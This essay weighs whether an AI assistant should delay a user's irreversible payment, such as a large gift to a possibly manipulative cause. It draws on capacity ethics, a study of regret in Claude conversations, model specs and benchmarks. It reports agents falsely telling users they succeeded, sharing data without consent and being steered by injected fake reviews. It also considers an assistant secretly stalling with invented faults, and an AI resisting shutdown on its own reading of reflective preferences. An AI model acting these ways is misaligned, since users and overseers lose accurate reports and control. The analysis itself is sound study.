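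### Wicclair's objection and the replies

The philosopher Mark Wicclair warned that a movable standard lets assessors override choices they dislike. Assessors who think a patient is taking too great a risk can demand a degree of understanding that hardly anyone could reach, then declare the patient incapable. A promise to respect every capable patient's choice means little if assessors may raise the standard until the patient fails. Wicclair also feared that assessors would accept almost any level of understanding from patients who agreed with their doctors.

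A case in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, shows that new information about risk can reverse a finding about capacity, even without new information about the patient's mind. One assessor decided that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to choose what she ate. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she did have capacity.

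The legal scholar Elyn Saks asked who gets to define harm when the assessor and the patient value different things. This is a serious problem in the saver's case, because whether the gift is a loss at all depends on whether it is judged by the saver's old values or new ones.

Wicclair's other main argument is that accepting and refusing a treatment are symmetrical, since they answer the same question and require a patient to understand the same facts. It therefore seems odd that someone could be capable of accepting a treatment but not of refusing it. Buchanan and Brock accepted that their view has this consequence. Brock later added that a patient who refuses must have reasoned differently from one who consents, or they would have reached the same answer.

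Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, offers a better reply. He agrees with Wicclair that a patient who can't validly refuse can't validly consent either. But he thinks a choice may demand more ability when one of its options is disastrous, whichever option the patient prefers. The standard can therefore be stricter for more dangerous choices and still be symmetrical, because it is the same for consent and refusal.

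Den Hartogh also concedes that the sliding scale tends to hide paternalism. Assessors who say that a patient lacks capacity may really mean that the harm is too great to allow. He would have them openly weigh the harm, the patient's abilities and values, and the wrong of overruling the patient. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, likewise deny that a finding of incompetence settles whether to overrule a refusal. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, would abandon the concept of capacity.

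Another reply is to keep the standard of ability fixed but vary how it is assessed. Wicclair himself accepts that assessors should want stronger evidence of capacity when the risk is high, and 12 of the works in Berens and Kim's review support only this version. Shipsides and colleagues add that the time and effort spent on the assessment could also vary. They argue that the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs most such cases in England and Wales, allows extra effort but not a higher standard of ability or proof. Under the Act, courts decide on the balance of probabilities whether someone lacks capacity, however much is at stake.

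A delay is closest to this last version. The assistant only takes longer before it acts, and doesn't have to call the saver incapable or demand better answers because the sum is large. This also deals with the problem of symmetry. A saver who decides not to give can reverse that decision next month, but a saver who gives can't, so the assistant can treat the two choices differently without implying anything about the saver's mind.

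Basing the delay on reversibility also reduces the scope for bias without eliminating it. Someone who despises the cause and someone who loves it can agree on whether a bank could recover the payment, but they will still disagree about how bad it would be if the payment couldn't be recovered.

### A rule for the saver's gift

Comparing the two mistakes gives a simple rule for delays, meant only as an illustration. Two of the letters have different meanings from before. Let *p* now be the chance that the saver disowns the gift within the waiting period, for whatever reason, and *r* the share of the loss that they couldn't recover after an immediate payment. *L* is the whole loss, as the saver would see it after disowning the gift, and *c* is the cost of waiting to a saver who doesn't disown it.

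If the assistant pays at once, a saver who would have disowned the gift loses *r* × *L*, and one who wouldn't loses nothing. If the assistant waits, the first saver cancels in time, and the second bears the cost *c*. On average, paying at once costs *p* × *r* × *L* and waiting costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. A delay is therefore worth imposing when

*p* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Suppose the gift is £100,000 and *p* is 0.1. If the saver could recover only a tenth of the money, *r* is 0.9 and the left side is £9,000. Dividing by 0.9, the share of savers who don't disown the gift, gives £10,000, so a delay is worthwhile if it costs each of them less than that. If the same saver, giving the same sum to the same cause, could recover all but 5% of it, the left side falls to £500, and a delay is worthwhile only if it costs less than about £556.

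The rule can also help us choose how long to wait. Suppose that 4% of savers disown such a gift within a week, 6% within two weeks, 7% within three and 7.5% within four, and that every week of waiting does each of the others £600 worth of harm, mostly frustration. The table shows the average gain from each delay, again with invented figures.

| Length of delay | 90% unrecoverable | 30% unrecoverable | 5% unrecoverable |
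|---|---|---|---|
| One week | £3,024 | £624 | −£376 |
| Two weeks | £4,272 | £672 | −£828 |
| Three weeks | £4,626 | £426 | −£1,324 |
| Four weeks | £4,530 | £30 | −£1,845 |

With these numbers, the best delay is three weeks for the gift that is hardest to recover, two weeks for the middle one, and none for the easiest. Beyond these delays, each extra week catches too few changes of mind to justify the burden on everyone else.

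The most important limit is that *p* is the chance that the saver will disown the gift in time, not the chance that they have been captured. Suppose the assistant knew that a manipulator had planted the saver's values, but only one such person in a thousand rejected those values within a month. With *r* at 0.9, a delay would be worth at most about £90, less than the £330 of interest lost by waiting. If planted values persist, *p* is close to zero and the rule gives no protection, however large and final the gift. It gives most protection to people whose enthusiasm is about to fade anyway, many of whom have not been manipulated.

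An assessor who dislikes the cause could also bring back Wicclair's problem by guessing a high value for *p*. Estimating *p* from how often customers cancel delayed payments of a similar size would leave less room for prejudice, although the figure would describe an average customer rather than the saver.

Feinberg would object to the whole calculation. In *Harm to Self*, he denies that there can be a "trivial interference" with a person's sovereignty over their own life, so nobody may weigh such interference against other considerations. The rule does weigh it, by including the saver's frustration in *c*. Arneson replies that people can infringe any right to a greater or lesser degree. Stealing a spare shirt button, for example, violates the owner's property rights only slightly. Arneson seems right here, since most people would mind a year's delay far more than a day's.

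### Why reversibility is hard to measure

The calculation treats *r* as a known number. In practice, *r* has to reflect how much the saver could recover, how quickly and at what expense. Someone who wins their money back after three years in court may have lost their home in the meantime. Restoration can also be partial in ways that are hard to measure. The OECD notes that a replanted forest may look much like the one that was cleared, but its ecology will be different.

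Often *r* also depends on another person's goodwill. The group might promise to refund the saver at any time, which would make the gift look almost perfectly reversible. If the group is honest, *r* is close to zero, but it may be close to one if the group is manipulating the saver and using the promise to get the money. The assistant should give much more weight to protection that the group doesn't control, such as an independent account that holds the money until a fixed date.

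Sometimes doing nothing is the irreversible choice. People who want to postpone action on climate change argue that the money spent may be wasted and impossible to recover. But the warming in the meantime may be irreversible too, so the OECD wants the analysis to include both. Waiting could also do permanent harm if the saver wants to pay for a relative's urgent operation. And if the saver asks the assistant to let a valuable insurance policy lapse, a rule that delays only actions wouldn't prevent the loss, because the saver is asking the assistant not to act. The assistant has to compare how easily the saver could recover from each outcome.

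Splitting a payment can get around this rule, just as it can get around a bank's checks. With the figures in the table, delaying a £100,000 gift by a week prevents an average loss of £3,600 at a cost of £576, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. For a £5,000 gift, it prevents an average loss of only £180. If the delay frustrates the saver just as much, the assistant should pay at once. But if the saver makes twenty such gifts and the assistant judges each one separately, it will send the whole £100,000 without delay.

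Adding up all payments to one recipient would solve this for money, unless the group opened a second account. Other commitments are harder to add up. Someone may spend more evenings with the group, then stop seeing old friends, then leave their job. They could reverse each step when they take it, but by the end they may have nobody to go back to. Similarly, Feinberg treats the decision to start taking an addictive drug as practically irrevocable because of what usually follows, even though one dose may do little lasting harm.

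The rule also leaves out everyone except the saver. A spouse may depend on the £100,000, and if the saver has second thoughts a year later, that won't restore the year's rent. If the cause is a real charity, it may use the money to hire staff, who would lose their jobs if it had to refund the gift. The easier it is for a giver to reclaim a gift, the less safely the recipient can spend it. Feinberg's rules of thumb don't settle such conflicts, because they concern people who endanger only themselves.

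The hardest cases are acts that change the person who performs them. A new parent may come to love a life they would once have dreaded, and an addict may never want to stop. Because sacrifice tends to strengthen commitment, a saver who gives away £100,000 today may be much less likely to disown the gift than one who has to wait. If the assistant estimated *p* from people who had already given, it would find few regrets and conclude that the gift was safe. By that measure, acts that leave people able to regret them would seem the most dangerous, and a drug that made every user love it would need no delay.

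The assistant can avoid part of this mistake by estimating *p* only from people whose gifts are still on hold, because their views haven't yet adjusted to the sacrifice. But this doesn't help with parenthood, where people may be unable to judge the new life until they have lived it. People who wait know less about that life than parents do, but parents judge it by values that becoming a parent has given them. Even if we know that a choice can't be undone, we still don't know whether someone who no longer wants to undo it has lost anything.

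## How could an AI system delay its user's irreversible decisions?

To apply such a rule, an AI assistant would need to know when to start a delay, what to tell its user and when to end it. The rule matters more if conversations with AI often lead people to do things they later disown, and one large study offers some evidence of how often this happens.

### Signs of regret in 1.5 million conversations

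*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out those with little at stake, such as requests for help with code. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the AI would distort the user's beliefs, that the user would leave moral judgements to it, and that the user would hand over decisions that should express their own values.

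In the moderate and severe cases, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret. The rates of severe risk in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the AI might distort | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

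If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, as in Sharma and colleagues' illustration, the last figure would mean about 18,000 regretted or otherwise distorted actions a day. The ratings are only approximate. More than 95% came within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who called everything "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

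The regretted actions were mostly messages. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Some of them told Claude, "It wasn't me." An hour's wait might have helped, although some users may have regretted the message only because of the reply it got.

Some people who had adopted false beliefs ended relationships or lost money, yet most went on believing. A short delay would probably have done little for them.

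The researchers found no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that people like the saver are unharmed. The method could detect such harm only if a user recognised it within the same conversation, and a captured saver would be more likely to thank the chatbot. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't have seen a change that took months.

### What developers ask of their models

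OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of anyone affected.

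These values can conflict when the saver asks for the transfer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which favours sending the money. But the Spec also has a new section on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what a person wants. The assistant may remember a year in which the saver never mentioned the cause. That could be a reason to doubt the instruction, or it could only reflect what the saver used to value.

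Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The saver's case is difficult because the instruction is clear but the origin of the wish behind it is in doubt.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should take special care before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then. But if a person wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy. The first instruction supports checking with the saver before paying, and the second suggests that the assistant should normally go ahead once the saver has confirmed.

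### Confirming an order is different from postponing it

Asking the saver to confirm an order protects against misunderstanding. If they meant £10,000 and typed an extra zero, they can correct the mistake within seconds. An assistant that postpones the order waits even though it has understood the order and the saver has confirmed it. Asking for confirmation five more times would not achieve the same thing, and would only annoy the saver and teach them to say yes without reading.

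Current AI agents are unreliable even at asking for confirmation. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models on simulated errands such as booking flights and renting flats. The users had told the agents to ask before sharing two specified personal details and before spending more than a set amount. In 22% of episodes, agents shared one of those details without asking.

Liu recorded needless questions separately, since an agent can easily avoid mistakes by asking about everything. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged about 2.4 needless questions per errand and still missed a third of the necessary ones. The most successful model, Gemma-4-31B, asked almost no needless questions but missed 18% of the necessary ones.

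Liu also tried changing the instructions on two of the models. Telling a model to ask when unsure, or not to bother the user, changed how often it asked more than it improved the timing of its questions. Neither a checklist of everything the test measured nor a filter that hid the website's promotions raised the success rate by more than 9 percentage points, and nothing Liu tried eliminated sharing without consent.

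By contrast, a simple program with fixed rules handled every errand correctly and asked no unnecessary questions. The simulation was simpler than real life, and the models ran with extended reasoning off or set low, so stronger systems may do better. Still, a developer who wants every £100,000 transfer to wait would be wise to put the rule in ordinary software between the assistant and the bank, rather than rely on the assistant's instructions.

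### Measuring how far an AI has moved its user

A delay postpones what people do after their values have changed. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on the change itself, which they call bounded influence. They compare a person's expected preferences while using an AI system with the preferences the same person would have had under a baseline, such as not using it. If Δ(*t*) is the gap between the two at time *t*, the system must satisfy

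Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every *t*.

*B* is a budget for the system's total influence over the whole period, and *δ* limits the gap at any one time.

Suppose a chatbot raises the saver's support for the cause by 10 points a month for seven months, from 20 to 90 out of 100. The table adds up the monthly gaps for three possible baselines.

| What would have happened without the chatbot | Support after seven months | Total gap |
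|---|---|---|
| Support stays at 20 | 20 | 280 |
| A persuasive friend adds 6 points a month | 62 | 112 |
| The group persuades the saver just as quickly | 90 | 0 |

With a budget of 150, the chatbot exceeds the limit in the first case but not in the others, although it has said exactly the same things to the saver. Nobody can observe these alternative histories. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, suggesting minimal intervention for some purposes and a human tutor for education. They acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing path includes serious harm, such as addiction.

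The saver's case may be one of those. If the group is already manipulating the saver, an assistant that presents good evidence against the cause will move the saver away from the no-intervention baseline, which uses up its budget. A limit meant to prevent manipulation would then also restrict how much the assistant could help someone who had been manipulated.

Kanwal and Tran intend *δ* to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, so a 30-point gap faces the same limit whether it opens overnight or over a year. Small, lasting changes also keep using up the budget. A permanent gap of 5 points adds up to 300 over five years, more than the chatbot's 280 in seven months.

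Another of their proposals supports delay more directly. When a system is unsure what a person's preferences are, or when those preferences conflict or seem unstable, Kanwal and Tran want it to preserve the person's future options rather than commit to a goal that may be mistaken. Keeping the £100,000 in the account for a while would preserve the saver's options. But the saver could object that their present preferences are clear and that the assistant is really unsure whether to respect them.

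### The Anchoring Problem

An assistant that has known the saver for years has to decide how much weight to give the saver's earlier values. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An assistant that always adopts the user's latest values "chases the horizon", and one that keeps to the user's original values "drops anchor".

Lang imagines an adviser that keeps one model of its user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and tries to bring the two closer together. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. The adviser mentions the user's wish to give up meat, and the user replies that the wish isn't theirs. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user may have changed, or the user may still hold the old value and be making excuses because the food smells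 good. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but someone making excuses could say either.

The saver would truthfully say, "I no longer believe that." Lang's scheme would probably count this as a real change of values, whether or not someone had planted the new ones. The scheme is better suited to detecting temptation and self-deception than values planted by someone else.

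Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what changed and why, and it expects a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. Users have to prove that their values really have changed, but not that the new values are better. Lang calls this "constructive friction". The adviser can't veto anything and withholds only an update to its own picture of the user.

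An assistant with access to a bank account also has to decide whether to pay while that conversation continues. If it paid only after hearing a convincing explanation, it would favour articulate and well-coached savers, as Feinberg's tribunal might. The questions are more useful for discussion during a delay than as a test for ending it.

### A three-week delay for the saver

Suppose the saver's assistant delays the gift by three weeks, the length that worked best in the earlier calculation for a gift this hard to recover.

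The delay applies to any payment, or series of payments to the same recipient within three months, that exceeds half of the saver's savings and that no bank or other independent party can reverse. Software calculates this from the account, without using the assistant's opinion of the recipient's cause. Having software decide also protects the decision from instructions hidden in what the language model reads. In Liu's tests, attempts to use fake reviews to make AI agents pass on personal details succeeded 41% of the time. A group could similarly tell assistants on its website that donations are exempt from delays.

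The assistant tells the saver about the delay as soon as they ask for the transfer. It gives the reason, the date the wait ends and a way to complain to a human, and it explains that the same rule applies to every payment of this kind. It should also mention that the saver can still send a smaller gift today, and that the rule binds only the assistant, so the saver may make the transfer themselves if their bank allows it.

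An assistant's delay is much weaker than a bank's hold because the saver can go around the assistant. A fraudster could talk the saver through the bank's own app in five minutes. But the delay also takes less away from the saver, who loses the assistant's help for three weeks and still has the use of their money. Both differences would shrink if people came to do all their banking through assistants and had no practical way around them.

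The length of the delay is fixed from the start, so the assistant can't extend it even if it still has doubts or the saver gave poor answers.

During the three weeks, the assistant offers to check the group's factual claims and to arrange a conversation with someone the saver chooses. It might suggest one person who still supports the cause and one who has left. It doesn't contact relatives without the saver's knowledge or spend the time arguing for the saver's old opinions. If it finds an error, it mentions it once, with the evidence.

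Urgent payments need an exception, but the saver's word isn't enough to justify one, because a manipulator can make up a deadline. The assistant could accept confirmation from a hospital or solicitor that it has contacted independently, and release only the amount needed by the deadline. If the saver fears losing a matching grant, a solicitor could hold the gift until the three weeks are over, provided the grant's donor agrees. The assistant should release money at once when someone needs it to leave a home or a community, because a delay could help the person they are trying to escape.

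When the period ends, the assistant asks the saver once whether to send the money. If they say yes, it pays the same day and adds no further warnings. If they don't reply, the money stays where it is and the assistant sends a reminder. If they say no, it cancels the transfer but lets them change their mind within a week without restarting the wait. If one answer in ten is untypical, as assumed earlier, the question alone would stop 10% of savers who have a settled wish to send the money, and this second chance reduces that to 1%.

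### Why the delay has to be open

An assistant could also secretly delay the payment for three weeks. It might invent a technical fault, request documents it doesn't need or keep promising to make the payment tomorrow. The money would be just as safe, and the saver would have no rule to resent.

But the saver couldn't challenge such a delay, get advice about it or choose another way to pay, because they wouldn't know it existed. They might also miss a real deadline while waiting for a repair that wasn't happening. And if they found out, they would have good reason to believe the group's warning that outsiders were working against them.

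OpenAI's and Anthropic's principles weigh against secretly delaying a user's decisions. OpenAI's value of honesty includes being truthful about what a model does. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline a task openly, but not to do a worse job while pretending that it isn't.

False reports are already a problem. Liu also had agents try to cancel services on simulated websites that put obstacles in their way. In 184 of the 440 cases where an agent failed, it told the user it had succeeded. Training an assistant to stall for the user's own good would add deliberate deception to these errors and make it harder for users to tell which reports to trust.

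### Who should set the delay?

| | The user | The provider | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the saver must wait | They asked for it earlier | It is the service's default | It applies to every provider |
| Who can relax it | The saver, after a wait | The company | Legislators or a regulator |
| Who hears complaints | The company, if anyone | The company | A regulator or court |
| Easiest way around it | Another assistant | Another provider | A foreign provider |

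A delay that the user sets has the strongest claim to respecting their autonomy, but only if they can't remove it on impulse. If the saver could switch off a three-week rule in ten seconds, the group would ask them to. One solution is to let users tighten the rule immediately but delay any loosening by three weeks.

Liu's experiment suggests that advance instructions can help. When users had ruled out special offers in advance, no website persuaded an agent to keep a subscription with one. Without that instruction, four models accepted offers or agreed to pause the service instead of cancelling it. But the agents that shared personal details without consent also had clear advance instructions, so agents don't always follow them.

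A default delay set by the provider would protect people who never thought of setting a rule. But the provider would have mixed motives. It might make the delay long to avoid blame for losses, or short to keep impatient customers from switching to a competitor.

A legal requirement would remove some of that competitive pressure and could give customers an independent appeal. It could apply without any suspicion of fraud, unlike the payment holds that banks already use. But legislators would have to choose one length of delay for very different people, and would struggle to define an irreversible action outside banking. Providers might sensibly first offer delays that users set themselves, then try a short default that users can decline in advance, and publish the results before legislators make delays compulsory.

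### When the assistant is the persuader

A chatbot that persuaded the saver to support the cause is poorly placed to protect the saver's money. Sharma and colleagues found that AI distorted people's beliefs more by agreeing too readily with what users already suspected than by inventing things. Users often asked for that agreement and rated these conversations higher than average, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse.

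Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a second AI system that scores possible replies. Researchers tested whether this could encourage unhealthy dependence. On 360 prompts written to invite such dependence, choosing the highest-scoring replies did not make it much more or less likely. Ordinary training of this kind may therefore have little effect on the problem.

A trigger based on arithmetic helps here because it doesn't depend on a biased assistant's judgement. The software that holds the payment could come from another company and use only the amount, the recipient and the account balance. It could work without checking what the chatbot said or whether it was right.

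The chatbot could still spend the three weeks keeping the saver's enthusiasm alive. It could at least stop bringing up the cause and stick to plain facts when asked about it. Lang recommends a similarly restrained style as the default for personal advisers, and thinks the danger is greatest for people who consult one constantly, are easily influenced and have few other people to talk to.

Providers could try to detect lonely or devoted users and make them wait longer. In the Claude study, signs of harm were more common among users who were strongly attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and can miss patterns that build up over time. But a longer wait for these users would mean judging the person, which a content-neutral delay is meant to avoid. Offering them more outside advice during the same three weeks would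 be fairer.

### Power over users

Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it means well. A system that decided which of its users' changes in values were authentic would be making an especially personal judgement on their behalf, and it could do so for millions of people at once.

A content-neutral delay avoids most of that judgement but still gives the provider power. Suppose a million customers a year each try to make one large transfer, worth £20,000 on average. With a three-week delay, the provider would be holding up about £1.15 billion at any time. The same delay can also affect some transfers more than others. It hardly matters for a gift to a university's endowment, but it can make a political donation useless if the money arrives after the election.

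OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company does not want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. By that standard, no provider should be able to decide privately whose transfers to delay. A provider should publish its rule and the number of transfers it delays, let outsiders check that it treats different causes alike, and have no power to renew a delay.

These limits would also make the delay less effective. An assistant that can't extend the wait has to send the money on day 21 even if it has become more worried about the saver. If it had evidence of a crime, and not just a suspicion that the saver had chosen badly, it could still report that evidence to the bank or the police, who have their own powers and are accountable for how they use them.

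### Slow users and fast rivals

Waiting three weeks does the saver little harm, because the saver isn't competing with anybody. But a company or government that habitually waits could gradually fall behind if its rivals let their AI systems act immediately.

Suppose two investment funds start with equal assets. One lets its AI commit money at once and earns 6% a year, while the other makes its AI wait and earns 5%. After 50 years, the fast fund is about 61% larger. But if a manipulator once persuaded the fast fund's owners to give away half of it, it would end up about 20% smaller than the slow one. The better policy depends on how often such losses happen and how much of the work has to wait. An AI can continue its research, negotiate and make reversible investments while its owners consider the irreversible decisions.

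Wei Dai raised a deeper version of this objection in the discussion under *The strategy-stealing assumption*. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, and an AI that goes along with them will do much worse for its user than one that understands what the user really wants and pursues it with superhuman skill, especially if hostile AI systems are ready to exploit every error. Wei Dai therefore saw a basic conflict between long-term success and corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

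Christiano replied that respecting a user's short-term preferences meant something more like making the user money and keeping them in control of it than obeying a crude order such as "start a car company". Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower preferences, and that the argument seemed to rely on narrow preferences to show that the AI was safe but on broad preferences to show that it could compete.

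Christiano then explained that he meant the preferences a person would have on reflection. For example, a user may not be able to tell whether they are still in control of a complicated situation, so the AI has to go by what they would count as control if they understood it. This gave Wei Dai a different worry, that the AI might resist the user's actual attempt to switch it off if it believed the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that following reflective preferences was not the same as being corrigible, and said people might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a precaution.

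The saver's assistant faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If it obeys the saver's present wish, it may send £100,000 to a manipulator. It could instead act on its own prediction of what the saver would want after proper reflection, but then it may never send the money, and the saver would have no way to prove the prediction wrong. Christiano conceded that reflection can go wrong, for instance if it leaves the person selfish and opposed to everything they value now.

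In the same discussion, Christiano suggested that one natural way for an AI to serve its user is to get into a good position and ask the user later. A delay on irreversible actions follows that strategy. The assistant keeps the money safe and available, collects information and then asks the saver again. The delay doesn't remove Wei Dai's conflict, because the saver may still give the wrong answer and the assistant will have to act on it.

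Another commenter, riceissa, distinguished between the person doing the reflecting and the AI predicting what the person would conclude. Prediction is faster, and a sufficiently capable AI might even be right more often. But no one, including the saver, can check a prediction about the saver's future values. Three weeks of actual reflection are slow and may change nothing, but the saver reaches the answer themselves.
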